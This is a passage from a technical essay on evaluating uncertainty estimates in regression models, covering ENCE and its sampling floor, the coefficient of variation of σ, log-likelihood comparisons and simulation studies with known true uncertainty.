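A model that meets this definition also has a mean z² of 1 over the whole set. Its quantiles can still be wrong, because the definition covers the size of the errors but not the shape of their distribution. σ can also be wrong for individual cases. If short and long parts receive the same σ, the short ones can have smaller errors than stated and the long ones larger errors, as long as the average is right. Pernot calls agreement at each σ "consistency" and agreement across the range of inputs "adaptivity". Checking adaptivity requires grouping the cases by an input such as length. For a model with a constant σ, Pernot recommends grouping by the predicted value.

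Since few cases share exactly the same σ, the practical test uses bins:

1. Sort the test cases by σ and divide them into N bins with equal numbers of cases.
2. In each bin, calculate the root mean variance, RMV, which is the square root of the average σ².
3. In the same bin, calculate the RMSE of the predictions.
4. Plot RMSE against RMV, with one point per bin.

The result is a reliability diagram. A calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal, and a point above it means that the model is overconfident at that level of σ. ENCE is the average relative distance from the diagonal:

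ENCE = (1/N) Σ |RMVⱼ − RMSEⱼ| / RMVⱼ

For instance, three bins with RMVs of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 mm and RMSEs of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 mm have gaps of 20%, 0% and 20%, so the ENCE is 13%. The diagram would show overconfidence where σ is small and underconfidence where it is large, but the ENCE does not show the direction of the gaps. It also gives overconfidence more weight than underconfidence by the same factor. An RMSE of twice the RMV counts as a 100% gap, whereas an RMSE of half the RMV counts as 50%.

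Definitions of ENCE vary. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) uses the name for a version with squared quantities, |RMV² − RMSE²| / RMV², under which an RMSE 20% above the RMV counts as a 44% discrepancy. Bins can also be chosen differently, and Harris and colleagues mention both equal-width bins and bins with balanced numbers of cases. Equal-width bins can leave very few cases at the upper end, where σ is largest. In an illustration by Dai and colleagues, the last of ten equal-width bins held only three of the 400 cases.

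### The floor under ENCE

Even a perfect model has an ENCE above zero, because the squared errors in a finite bin never average exactly σ². Suppose a bin contains m cases with Gaussian errors and the model states the correct σ for all of them. The mean squared error divided by σ² then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √(2/m). Taking the square root halves small relative deviations, so the ratio of RMSE to RMV has a standard deviation of about 1/√(2m). The average absolute deviation of a Gaussian quantity is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. Therefore

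ENCE of a perfect model ≈ 0.8 / √(2m)

With 50 cases per bin, the floor is 8%. Lowering it to 2% takes about 800 cases per bin, or 8,000 for a diagram with ten bins.

Splitting a fixed test set into more bins leaves fewer cases in each, so the floor rises with the square root of the number of bins. Pernot (2023) shows this by simulation in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*. With 5,000 perfectly calibrated cases, the ENCE was about 5% for 36 bins, and four times as many bins would double it.

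The floor also depends on the shape of the error distribution, which is usually unknown. Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, generated thousands of calibrated data sets, each with 2,000 to 16,000 cases. With Gaussian errors, the average ENCE was 0.56 × √(bins/cases), which agrees with the formula above. With errors from a Student-t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the factor was about 0.78 instead of 0.56, which raises the floor from 8% to about 11% at 50 cases per bin.

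When miscalibration is large, however, the random deviations mostly cancel in the average across bins. If every σ is 20% too small, for example, RMSE exceeds RMV by about 25% in nearly every bin, so ENCE is close to 25% for any reasonable number of bins. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023), also by Pernot, explains that ENCE measures bias when the model is badly calibrated and random scatter when it is well calibrated. ENCE can therefore show that raw uncertainties are poor, but it is unsuited to deciding whether recalibrated ones are good enough. A perfectly calibrated model could have an ENCE of 8% with 50 cases per bin, but with 5,000 per bin the same value would indicate miscalibration.

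ENCE values are comparable only between test sets of the same size that use the same bins, so *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) uses 15 bins for every method. To test a single model, Pernot suggests calculating ENCE with several different numbers of bins, plotting the results against the square root of the number of bins, and extending a straight line back to zero. The intercept estimates the miscalibration that remains once the scatter is removed, and its confidence interval should include zero if the model is calibrated. For 13,885 predicted molecular energies, the original study had reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins. Pernot's intercept was 1.9%, which is small but distinguishable from zero. The plot also showed that a few very large errors, all in the bin with the largest σs, had inflated ENCE when there were few bins.

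Another approach is to simulate the floor by drawing artificial errors from the model's own σs, but this requires assuming a shape for the errors. One of the sets Pernot examined contains 2,040 predictions and has an ENCE of 9.7% with 20 bins. The simulated floor was 5.8% with Gaussian errors and 8.3% with Student-t errors, and the model failed the test under the Gaussian assumption but passed under the Student-t. The failure is more credible for this set because its standardised errors were nearly Gaussian, but those in most of the nine sets were not.

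### What c_v adds

A model can have a perfect expected ENCE while predicting the same σ for every case. If the RMSE over all parts is 1.08 mm, then σ = 1.08 mm is calibrated, but it doesn't help an inspector choose which parts to measure again. Levi and colleagues added the uncertainty dispersion, c_v, to detect this. It is zero when σ is constant.

Their advice that c_v should ideally be high, a preference Dai and colleagues share, holds only in limited circumstances. The right value depends on the data and on what the inputs indicate about the size of the errors. The correct c_v is large if the errors differ greatly in size, but if they are about the same size everywhere, it is close to zero and a higher value is a fault.

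c_v also does not show whether the variation in σ is justified. The random widths in the Cauchy example have a c_v of 0.76, well above any value in Levi and colleagues' road-scene experiment. A single extreme σ can also produce a high c_v. If 99 cases have σ = 1 mm and one has σ = 20 mm, c_v is 1.6. For this reason, Pernot warns that c_v is not robust.

Rescaling every σ by a constant s leaves c_v unchanged, as noted earlier, because the factor cancels:

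s · SD(σ) / (s · σ̄) = SD(σ) / σ̄

Recalibrating a model by a single factor can greatly reduce its ENCE but does not change how much its σs vary relative to their mean. A model whose σs are all ten times too small therefore has the same c_v as the corrected model.

Some papers calculate the rank correlation between σ and the absolute error to test whether larger σs go with larger errors. Like c_v, this correlation does not change when every σ is multiplied by a constant, but unlike c_v, it requires labels. A perfect model does not reach a correlation of 1, since a case with a large σ can still have a small error by chance. When Pernot simulated perfectly calibrated Gaussian errors from the σs of the nine published sets, the average correlation ranged from 0.11 to 0.57. A low correlation may therefore mean only that the σs differ little from one another.

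### What a varying σ is worth

Under certain assumptions, c_v can be converted into the gain in expected log-likelihood of one model over another. Both models predict Gaussian distributions with the same means. The first model's σ varies between cases and is calibrated at each level, while the second model uses a constant σ_c that is calibrated over the whole set.

The Gaussian log-likelihood is −½ log(2π) − log σ − z²/2. For the model with a varying σ, calibration makes the average of z² equal to 1, so

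elpd (varying) = −½ log(2π) − E[log σ] − ½

For the constant to be calibrated, σ_c² must equal the overall mean squared error, which is the average of σ². The average of z² is again 1, so

elpd (constant) = −½ log(2π) − ½ log E[σ²] − ½

Subtracting leaves

gain = ½ log E[σ²] − E[log σ]

By Jensen's inequality this is never negative. To express it in terms of c_v, assume that σ is log-normally distributed across cases, with log σ having mean a and variance t². Then E[log σ] = a and E[σ²] = exp(2a + 2t²), so the gain is a + t² − a = t². The coefficient of variation of a log-normal quantity satisfies c_v² = exp(t²) − 1. Therefore

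gain = log(1 + c_v²)

For c_v = 0.4, the gain is log 1.16, or 0.15 nats per measurement, so the varying σ typically gives the measured value 16% more density than the constant σ does. The gain is 0.01 nats for c_v = 0.1 and 0.69 nats for c_v = 1.

The errors need not be Gaussian, since the derivation uses only their mean square at each σ. The log-normal assumption matters little when c_v is small, because the gain is then close to c_v² for most distributions of σ without extreme values. For example, if σ is 0.6 mm in half the cases and 1.4 mm in the other half, c_v is again 0.4 and the gain is 0.16 nats. The derivation does require the model to be calibrated at each σ.

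Shuffling the same log-normal σs among the cases shows why. The average σ and c_v do not change, but σ is no longer related to the error. With c_v = 0.4, the mean z² rises to 1.81. Multiplying every σ by 1.35 brings the mean back to 1 and gives the best log-likelihood that a single factor can achieve. Even then, the shuffled model scores worse than the constant σ by log(1 + c_v²), exactly the amount by which the correct σs score better than the constant. The ENCE values in the table are for a test set so large that the floor is negligible.

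| Stated σ | Mean z² | ENCE | c_v | Log-likelihood relative to constant σ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Correct for each level | 1 | 0% | 0.4 | +0.15 |
| Shuffled and rescaled | 1 | 30% | 0.4 | −0.15 |

The mean z² is the same for all three models. The c_v separates the model with constant σ from the other two, but it can't separate the correct σs from the shuffled ones. That requires a check at each level of σ.

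Most real models probably fall somewhere between the correct and the shuffled case. Suppose the typical error grows in proportion to σ^k, where k = 1 means that it follows σ fully and k = 0 that it does not follow at all. The same calculation, with the best single rescaling factor, gives

gain = (2k − 1) log(1 + c_v²)

The break-even point is k = ½, so a varying σ improves on a constant one only if errors are at least 41% larger when the stated uncertainty is twice as large. At the break-even point, the σs vary more than the typical sizes of the errors do. Replacing each σ with a suitable multiple of its square root would restore calibration at each level. If c_v were initially 0.4, this would lower it to 0.19 and improve the log-likelihood by 0.04 nats, so a better model can have a lower c_v.

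### When to divide σ by the mean

The relative predictive spread, σ/|μ|, is meant to make uncertainties comparable between small and large quantities. It depends on where the scale has its zero, so it works only if zero means none of the quantity. A forecast of 5 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C has a relative spread of 0.4, but the same forecast in kelvins has a relative spread of 0.007. The standardised errors, coverage, ENCE and c_v are identical on both scales because moving the zero changes neither the errors nor σ.

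Means close to zero also distort averages of the ratio. If σ is still 2 °C, a forecast of 0.1 °C has a ratio of 20, and one such case can dominate the average over a test set. If nine forecasts have a ratio of 0.1 and one has a ratio of 20, the average is about 2.1, which is not close to any of the individual ratios.

Standardised labels make both problems common. Many developers subtract the training mean from the labels and divide by the standard deviation before fitting a model. With a training mean of 20 mm and a standard deviation of 8 mm, the prediction for part B changes from 20 mm to 0, and its relative spread rises from 5% to infinity. Part A stays at 5% and part C rises to 15%, although all three were 5% in millimetres. Anyone who reports this ratio should first convert the predictions back to their original units.

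For quantities that are always positive and have errors roughly proportional to their size, such as many concentrations, a logarithmic scale is often better than a ratio. The model predicts the logarithm of the quantity with a standard deviation s. Changing from grams to milligrams shifts every predicted logarithm by the same amount and does not change s. For small values, s is nearly equal to the relative spread, so s = 0.05 means an uncertainty of about 5%. For larger values, it is better to express the interval as a factor. With s = 0.5, the 95% interval runs from the median divided by 2.7 to the median multiplied by 2.7. A Gaussian on the original scale would be implausible here, because its 95% interval includes negative concentrations once σ/μ exceeds about 0.5.

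The plain σ is preferable if the quantity can be zero or negative, as with temperatures in Celsius, profits or the difference between two measurements. It also suits errors of about the same size across the range, such as those of an instrument accurate to 0.1 mg. On a logarithmic scale, that instrument's noise would appear very large for the smallest samples. The choice also depends on the intended use. If a part has to fit a hole with 2 mm of clearance, the relevant uncertainty is in millimetres, however long the part is.

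The choice of scale also changes c_v. Parts A, B and C have σs of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 mm, which give a c_v of 0.5. Each σ is 5% of the predicted length, so on a logarithmic scale all three are about 0.05 and c_v is essentially zero. The c_v of 0.5 is therefore not evidence that the model distinguishes easy cases from hard ones, because a model that set σ to 5% of the predicted length for every part would do just as well. When errors grow with the size of the quantity, the fair baseline for a varying σ is a constant percentage instead of a constant number of millimetres.

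## Tests in which the true uncertainty is known

With real measurements, the correct value of a model's σ is unknown. Wibbeke and colleagues point out that the metrics used to evaluate σ therefore can't be validated directly. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true mean and σ of every case, and can then see which faults a metric detects or misses.

### Five forecasters

Suppose two machines make parts with an average length of 20 mm. Lengths from the new machine have a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and lengths from the worn machine have one with a standard deviation of 3 mm. Each machine makes half the parts. Five forecasters predict the lengths:

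- The correct forecaster states a mean of 20 mm and the right σ for each machine.
- The constant forecaster states a mean of 20 mm and σ = 2.24 mm for every part. This is the square root of the average variance, (1 + 9)/2 = 5.
- The random forecaster states a mean of 20 mm and a σ of 1 mm or 3 mm, chosen by chance.
- The halved forecaster states a mean of 20 mm but a σ of only 0.5 mm or 1.5 mm.
- The biased forecaster states the right σ for each machine but a mean of 22 mm.

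The table gives their exact expected results, without sampling noise. ENCE uses one bin for each stated σ.

| Forecaster | Expected log-likelihood (nats) | Mean z² | ENCE | c_v | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −1.97 | 1 | 0% | 0.5 | 95% |
| Constant | −2.22 | 1 | 0% | 0 | 93% |
| Random | −2.86 | 2.78 | 75% | 0.5 | 85% |
| Halved | −2.78 | 4 | 100% | 0.5 | 67% |
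| Biased | −3.08 | 3.22 | 72% | 0.5 | 69% |

The random forecaster's mean squared error is 5 mm² whether its predicted σ is 1 mm or 3 mm, so the mean z² is the average of 5/1 and 5/9, or 2.78. The average of log σ is ½ log 3, or 0.55. The expected log-likelihood is therefore −0.92 − 0.55 − 2.78/2 = −2.86. The RMSE is 2.24 mm in both bins, which differs from the predicted 1 mm and 3 mm by 124% and 25%, so the ENCE is 75%.

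Four of the five forecasters, including those with the best and worst log-likelihoods, have the same c_v. The constant forecaster has a lower c_v but the second-best log-likelihood, so preferring a high c_v would mean ranking it below three forecasters with worse log-likelihoods.

The relative predictive spread is no better a guide. It averages 10% for the correct forecaster and 9.1% for the biased one, because the same σs are divided by 22 instead of 20. The forecaster with the worst log-likelihood therefore looks slightly more certain than the correct one. The halved forecaster has the lowest spread, at 5%.

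Even a log-likelihood can mislead if it is calculated from the predictions alone. The earlier formula for the expected log-likelihood of a calibrated Gaussian model contains only the model's σs, and Pernot uses it, with the sign reversed, as a reference value for the NLL. This reference log-likelihood is −1.97 for the correct, random and biased forecasters, −2.22 for the constant one and −1.28 for the halved one, so the halved forecaster has the highest value even though it is overconfident. The actual expected log-likelihood is lower than the reference by half of (mean z² − 1), which requires labels to calculate and is 1.5 nats for the halved forecaster.

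Of the three faulty forecasters, the halved one has the best log-likelihood, followed by the random one and then the biased one. ENCE reverses this order. Neither ranking shows how easily a developer could repair them. Doubling every σ turns the halved forecaster into the correct one. Multiplying the random forecaster's σs by 1.67, the best single factor, brings its mean z² to 1 and its coverage to 93%. Both match the constant forecaster's values, but the random forecaster's log-likelihood is about a quarter of a nat lower, at −2.48, and its ENCE is still 45%. Scaling the biased forecaster's σs raises its log-likelihood to −2.55 at best, whereas subtracting 2 mm from its means repairs it completely.

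A reliability diagram helps identify the fault. The halved forecaster's two points lie on a line twice as steep as the diagonal. The random forecaster's RMSE is 2.24 mm at both levels of σ, so its line is flat. The biased forecaster's RMSE rises from 2.24 mm to 3.61 mm and stays above the diagonal. The average signed error distinguishes the biased forecaster, for which it is −2 mm, from the others, for which it is zero.

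### Different forecasts with the same coverage

Statisticians have long used artificial forecasters in this way. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) drew a number μ from a standard Gaussian 10,000 times, and each time drew a measurement from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation 1. Their ideal forecaster uses μ to state the correct distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always states the overall distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Two more forecasters use μ but add deliberate errors. The unfocused forecaster mixes the correct distribution with a copy shifted up or down by 1 at random. The other, named after Hamill, who devised it, shifts the mean up by 0.5, shifts it down by 0.5, or inflates the variance to 1.69, each a third of the time.

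All four pass the usual checks over the whole test set. Their values of u = F(y) are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and their 90% intervals cover between 89.5% and 90.7% of the measurements. But their average NLL differs: 1.41 for the ideal forecaster, 1.52 for Hamill's, 1.53 for the unfocused one and 1.75 for the climatological one.

Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, reused this design with six forecasters and 1,000 draws. They assumed that users receive only a 90% interval, so they used the interval score because they could not compute a log-likelihood. This score is the width of the interval plus 20 times the distance by which the measurement falls outside it, and lower scores are better.

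| Forecaster | Stated distribution | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Mean μ, variance 1 | 88% | 3.29 | 4.23 |
| Unfocused | Half ideal, half shifted by 1 | 89% | 3.68 | 4.56 |
| Climatological | Mean 0, variance 2 | 91% | 4.65 | 5.92 |
| Mean-biased | Mean μ + 1 or μ − 1 at random, variance 1 | 73% | 3.29 | 6.55 |
| Mixed | Climatological or sign-biased at random | 73% | 3.95 | 10.46 |
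| Sign-biased | Mean −μ, variance 1 | 56% | 3.29 | 14.55 |

The ideal, mean-biased and sign-biased forecasters have the same average width, although their scores range from the best to the worst. Their coverage differs, but the mean-biased forecaster has the same coverage as the mixed one, which misses by more. The mean-biased forecaster scores worse than the climatological one, even though it uses some information about μ and the climatological one uses none. Similarly, the biased forecaster of part lengths scores worse than the constant one.

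Allen and colleagues then measure how much of each score comes from miscalibration by recalibrating the intervals and seeing how far the score falls. They recalibrate with a regression that preserves order, so higher intervals stay higher. This gives the mean-biased forecaster approximately the right coverage with an average width of 3.86, wider than the ideal 3.29 because recalibration can allow for the random shifts but can't remove them. The sign-biased forecaster ends up with the same width as the recalibrated climatological one, 4.56. Reversing the sign of its means would make it ideal, but a method that preserves order can't do that. Allen and colleagues argue that such a reversed relationship is unlikely in practice. Their method needs at least about 500 cases.

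### Random σs that passed the quantile check

Levi and colleagues carried out a similar test with a neural network. They simulated 50,000 cases, each with an input x between 0.1 and 1 and a measurement from a Gaussian with mean x and standard deviation x, so the correct σ was x. They trained a four-layer network to predict the mean but replaced its σ with a random number between 1 and 10. They then recalibrated it on 6,000 separate cases with the quantile method of Kuleshov and colleagues.

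After recalibration, the share of measurements below each predicted quantile matched the stated share almost perfectly. But the recalibrated σs were still unrelated to the true ones, as the reliability diagram clearly showed.

As a control, Levi and colleagues let the network learn σ from the data, and the learned values were almost exactly correct. After recalibration, the quantile check gave nearly the same result for the learned σs as for the random ones, but the reliability diagram clearly distinguished the two.

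The coefficient c_v could not have separated the random values of σ from the correct ones either. Random values spread evenly between 1 and 10 have the same relative spread as correct values spread evenly between 0.1 and 1, so c_v is 0.47 for both. If the means are right, the RMSE is about 0.61 whatever σ the network predicts, so rescaling σ by the best single factor still leaves an ENCE of about 50%.

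The road-scene experiment by the same researchers shows what rescaling can achieve when σ does contain information. They don't know the true σ there, but the network's errors rose steadily with its stated σ before recalibration, and were larger than stated at every level. The factors of 1.1 to 1.2 mentioned earlier reduced ENCE for all four coordinates of the boxes around objects:

| Coordinate | ENCE before | ENCE after scaling | ENCE after quantile method | c_v throughout |
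|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% | 0.40 |
| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 0.33 |
| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 12.6% | 0.38 |
| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 11.2% | 0.26 |

The vertical position and the width started with almost the same ENCE, but scaling lowered it more for the vertical position. This is probably because the σs for the vertical position were too small by a similar factor throughout, while those for the width were wrong by different factors at different levels. The remaining ENCE of 5% to 8% is probably not just the floor, which would be about 1% for Gaussian errors with 37,000 independent objects in 20 bins.

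The quantile method did better than scaling on two coordinates and worse on the other two. It can therefore be useful for recalibration, even though the quantile check is a poor way to evaluate the result.

Levi and colleagues also ran the road-scene test with an untrained σ output, whose values depended on random starting weights. Quantile recalibration again produced an almost perfect calibration curve, and the reliability diagram again exposed the problem. This control is possible on any data set, because a developer can create uninformative σs by shuffling a model's σs among the test cases. If a metric doesn't get worse after shuffling, it isn't testing whether the σs belong to the right cases.

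### Higher likelihood with less accurate predictions

The log-likelihood penalised every fault in the table of five forecasters, but it can still be higher for a model with much worse mean predictions. Deshpande and colleagues showed this by fitting two Gaussian processes to 100 training points from a sine wave plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.1, then testing them on 10,000 new points.

One process assumed a repeating pattern and recovered the wave, with an RMSE of 0.355, but the researchers had fixed its noise variance at 1.6, sixteen times the true value. The other process fitted its own noise variance but missed the wave, predicting values near zero everywhere and treating the wave as noise. Its RMSE was 0.737, yet it had the higher test log-likelihood.

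The Gaussian formula explains the result. A noise variance of 1.6 gives the accurate model a σ of at least 1.26, more than three times its RMSE. With σ = 1.26, its log-likelihood is about −1.19. The inaccurate model's log-likelihood is about −1.11 if its σ roughly equals its RMSE. With σ = 0.355, the accurate model would have scored about −0.38, well above the inaccurate model. Which model is better therefore depends on whether a user will take the σs as supplied or recalibrate them first.

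In their other example, no one fixes σ at a bad value. Deshpande and colleagues generated 100,000 training cases in which the mean of y equals x, for x between 0 and 25, and the noise has a Laplace distribution with variance 1. This distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. They compared two linear models on 395,000 test cases:

| Model | Mean | Noise | Test log-likelihood | RMSE |
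|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Correct form | Wrong shape | −1.420 | 1.000 |
| Laplace | Intercept fixed at 0.45 instead of 0 | Correct shape | −1.389 | 1.025 |

The differences are far larger than the sampling error. The true distribution has an expected log-likelihood of −1.347. The Gaussian model's is about 0.07 nats lower because its shape is wrong, and the Laplace model's is about 0.04 nats lower because its intercept is wrong. The fitted slope partly compensates for the wrong intercept, so the predicted mean is about 0.45 too high at x = 0 and about 0.2 too low at x = 25. These errors raise the RMSE by only 2.5%, because most of the prediction error is noise.

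Both rankings are valid for what they measure, so the Gaussian model is the better choice for someone who needs only the best single guess, and the Laplace model for someone who needs probabilities. A Laplace model with a free intercept would be better than either.

A high log-likelihood also doesn't show that a model has the right amount of each kind of uncertainty. Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to 100 points whose noise variance grew with x, using a model with a constant variance of 1, which was too small. Widening the distribution over the line's parameters, which represents epistemic uncertainty, improved the test log-likelihood because it made up for the missing noise. However, the 95% interval for the slope grew from 0.63 to 1.07 under the exact calculation to between −0.29 and 1.99 in the version with the highest test log-likelihood, so an analyst using that version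 could no longer conclude that y rises with x.

Even when the model was correctly specified, some approximations fitted to only ten training points had a higher test log-likelihood than the exact Bayesian calculation. That might suit a user who only wants to predict new measurements, but the test log-likelihood would be a poor guide to how closely an approximation matches the exact calculation.

### Coverage at individual inputs

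A single test set has a further limitation for evaluating epistemic uncertainty. In *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021) distinguish two kinds of interval. A prediction interval should contain a new measurement at a given input, so it includes the noise. A confidence interval should contain the true function value, which is the mean of all possible measurements at that input, so it includes only epistemic uncertainty.

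They illustrate the problem with a straight line through the origin, y = ax. Suppose a method gives perfectly calibrated 95% confidence intervals for the slope a. If the interval from any one data set contains the true slope, the intervals for the line contain the true value at every x, and if it misses, they miss at every x except zero. Coverage over a test set is therefore either 100% or 0%, even though the method is perfectly calibrated. More test cases would not help, since they all share the same fitted slope. The remedy is to repeat the experiment with new training data and calculate the coverage at each input over the repetitions.

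Sluijterman and colleagues tested two common methods this way. The bootstrap trains 50 networks on random resamples of the data. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network and makes 100 predictions, each with a different random part of the network switched off. Both methods use the disagreement between predictions to estimate epistemic uncertainty, and both add the same noise variance for every input.

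The first simulation had a smooth curve, 1,000 training cases and constant noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. In each of 100 repetitions, both methods' prediction intervals had close to the right coverage. Their confidence intervals were much less reliable. At some inputs the 80% confidence intervals contained the true curve in every repetition, and at others they almost never did.

Such errors can be hard to see in prediction intervals when noise makes up most of σ. If the epistemic standard deviation is 0.02 and the noise standard deviation is 0.2, the total is √(0.0004 + 0.04), or 0.201. Doubling the epistemic part raises the total to only 0.204. No realistic test set would be large enough to detect that change from the coverage of prediction intervals, although the confidence intervals would be twice as wide.

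Prediction intervals can also be wrong at individual inputs. In another simulation, the standard deviation of the noise was 0.1 + x², although both methods assume constant noise. The average coverage of the 90% prediction intervals was 86% for the bootstrap and 83% for dropout, so the bootstrap was better on average. Sluijterman and colleagues also averaged the squared difference between the coverage at each input and 0.9. This Brier score was 0.011 for the bootstrap and 0.005 for dropout, so dropout was better by this measure.

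The two parts of the score explain the reversal. The bootstrap's average shortfall of 0.04 contributes only 0.0016, so most of its score comes from coverage that is too high at some inputs and too low at others. Dropout's average shortfall of 0.07 contributes about 0.005, which is nearly all of its score. Its intervals were too narrow at almost every input, and their coverage fell short by a similar amount, which is usually easier to repair than an error that varies between inputs.

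Dropout did worse in a simulation with few training cases near the middle of the input range. Epistemic uncertainty should be larger there, and the bootstrap's confidence intervals did widen, but dropout's narrowed. Yet dropout's 80% prediction intervals covered 83.1% of the test measurements, closer to the target than the bootstrap's 86.8%, so a developer who relied on coverage would have chosen dropout.

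Sluijterman and colleagues built a more realistic test from the Boston Housing data, a standard set of 506 house-price records. They fitted one random forest to the prices and another to the first forest's squared errors. They treated the two forests' predictions as the true mean and variance, and used them to generate new prices for the same houses. Average coverage of the 80% prediction intervals was again close to the target in most repetitions, but the intervals were too wide or too narrow at almost every individual input. For confidence intervals, the Brier score was 0.147 for the bootstrap and 0.042 for dropout, partly because dropout's intervals were more than twice as wide. The simulated prices are only as realistic as the two forests, which were shallow and may have missed complicated patterns. Still, a developer can build such a simulation from almost any data set and compare methods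 on it before testing them on the real labels.

### What the true distribution scores

A simulation can also test the metrics themselves, by scoring the true distribution alongside the models. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression* for four metrics: the NLL, a calibration error based on the quantile check, the rank correlation between σ and the absolute error, and the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE).

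AUSE measures how well σ sorts cases by the size of their errors:

1. Remove the test cases with the largest σ step by step, and plot the mean absolute error of the rest.
2. Do the same again, but remove the cases with the largest actual errors.
3. Divide both curves by the mean absolute error of the full set, and calculate the area between them.

An AUSE of zero means that σ ranks the cases exactly as their errors do.

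The researchers generated four data sets, each with 100,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases. The first had constant noise, and the second had noise that varied with the input. In the third, each measurement came from one of two separate curves with equal probability. The fourth had no training data in the middle 30% of the input range, but its test set included that region. They trained an ensemble of five networks whose combined prediction is a single Gaussian, and an energy-based model, which can represent distributions of any shape.

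| Data | NLL, true distribution | NLL, ensemble | NLL, energy-based | AUSE, true distribution | AUSE, ensemble | AUSE, energy-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | −0.90 | −0.88 | −0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Varying noise | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Two curves | −0.79 | 0.81 | −0.65 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Training gap | −1.59 | 36.4 | 31.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.39 |

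The true distribution has the best NLL on every data set, as it should on average for a strictly proper score, but it doesn't always have the best AUSE. When the noise is constant, the correct σ is the same for every case and can't sort them, so even the true distribution has an AUSE of 0.59. The energy-based model did slightly better, presumably by chance.

The reversal is more serious for the data with two curves, 0.5 + cos(2πx) and 0.5 − cos(2πx), which have little noise around each curve. The ensemble predicted a mean halfway between the curves and a large σ. Nearly every error was therefore about one σ in size, so AUSE was close to zero. But the ensemble placed its highest density between the curves, where measurements rarely occur, and its NLL was 1.6 nats worse than that of the true distribution.

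The mean z² and ENCE would also miss this fault, which was in the shape of the ensemble's distribution. A Gaussian with exactly the right mean and σ at every input would pass both tests, and its NLL would be about 0.78, close to the ensemble's 0.81. The quantile-based calibration error did detect the fault, at 0.023 for the ensemble against 0.0001 for the true distribution. Random σs can pass this check, but it was useful here because it tests the shape of the distribution as well as its width.

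On the data with a training gap, both models were far too confident inside the gap. Assuming the ensemble did well elsewhere, its errors there must typically have been about 16 times the stated σ for its average NLL to reach 36. The calibration error was only 0.015, because it counts how many measurements fall beyond each quantile and ignores how far beyond they fall. The ensemble was worse than the energy-based model by NLL but better by calibration error.

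Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues advise against rank correlation because it was near zero throughout, even for the true distribution. That result is hard to believe for the data with varying noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 |cos(1.5πx)|, which gives a rank correlation of about 0.5 between the correct σ and the absolute error, but they report 0.03. Their AUSE for the same data also shows that σ sorted the cases by error fairly well. The near-zero values probably come from a calculation error, so they are not a good reason to abandon the metric.

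They also tested a real task, estimating depth from pairs of photographs, with known amounts of noise added to the images. As the noise increased to its highest level, the average error rose from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels, while the calibration error fell from 0.27 to 0.17 and AUSE fell from 0.16 to 0.10. Both metrics improved even though the predictions became much less accurate, so neither can replace a measure of accuracy.

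### Testing each kind of uncertainty separately

To check a model's aleatoric and epistemic estimates separately, researchers need data for which they know both uncertainties. Most standard data sets don't provide even the aleatoric uncertainty. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) therefore adds two sources for which it is known: a computer simulation of materials under deformation, and a collection of face photographs with several labels each, where disagreement between the labels shows the aleatoric uncertainty directly.

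Bias makes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty particularly hard to separate. *Position* (2025) argues that methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete. Its simulated data have a complicated curve with little noise on the left and a simple curve with a lot of noise on the right, so a good method should report mostly epistemic uncertainty on the left and mostly aleatoric uncertainty on the right. But if every member of an ensemble misses the same bend in the curve, the members agree, and the epistemic estimate is too low. The resulting errors look like noise, which makes the aleatoric estimate too high.

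Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, measure this effect on a larger scale. They kept the real inputs of 13 data sets but generated new target values from random functions with known noise. Since they knew how the functions had arisen, they could calculate which functions remained plausible after a model had seen its training data. For squared error, they define the true epistemic uncertainty at an input as

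epistemic = variance of the plausible functions + (model's prediction − their average)²

Suppose the plausible functions' predictions for one part have a mean of 20 mm and a standard deviation of 0.6 mm, and an ensemble's mean prediction is 21 mm. The epistemic uncertainty is the variance plus the squared bias, 0.36 + 1 = 1.36 mm². If the members' predictions also have a standard deviation of 0.6 mm, the ensemble's estimate is only 0.36 mm², which matches the variance among the plausible functions but omits the squared bias.

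The benchmark combines the 13 data sets with three families of functions, four kinds of noise and two patterns of training data to make 312 tasks. Wizgall and colleagues ran 17 methods on them. The rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. Two methods based on Gaussian processes did best on both. For every method, the epistemic estimate followed the variance of the plausible functions more closely than it followed the full epistemic uncertainty, so the methods tended to miss the bias term.

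Many methods also failed to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In the simulated data, the variance of the plausible functions had an average rank correlation of 0.42 with the noise, so the two estimates should be somewhat correlated. For one method based on decision trees, the correlation between them was 1.00, so its epistemic estimate ranked the cases exactly as its aleatoric estimate did and added no information about which cases were uncertain for lack of data.

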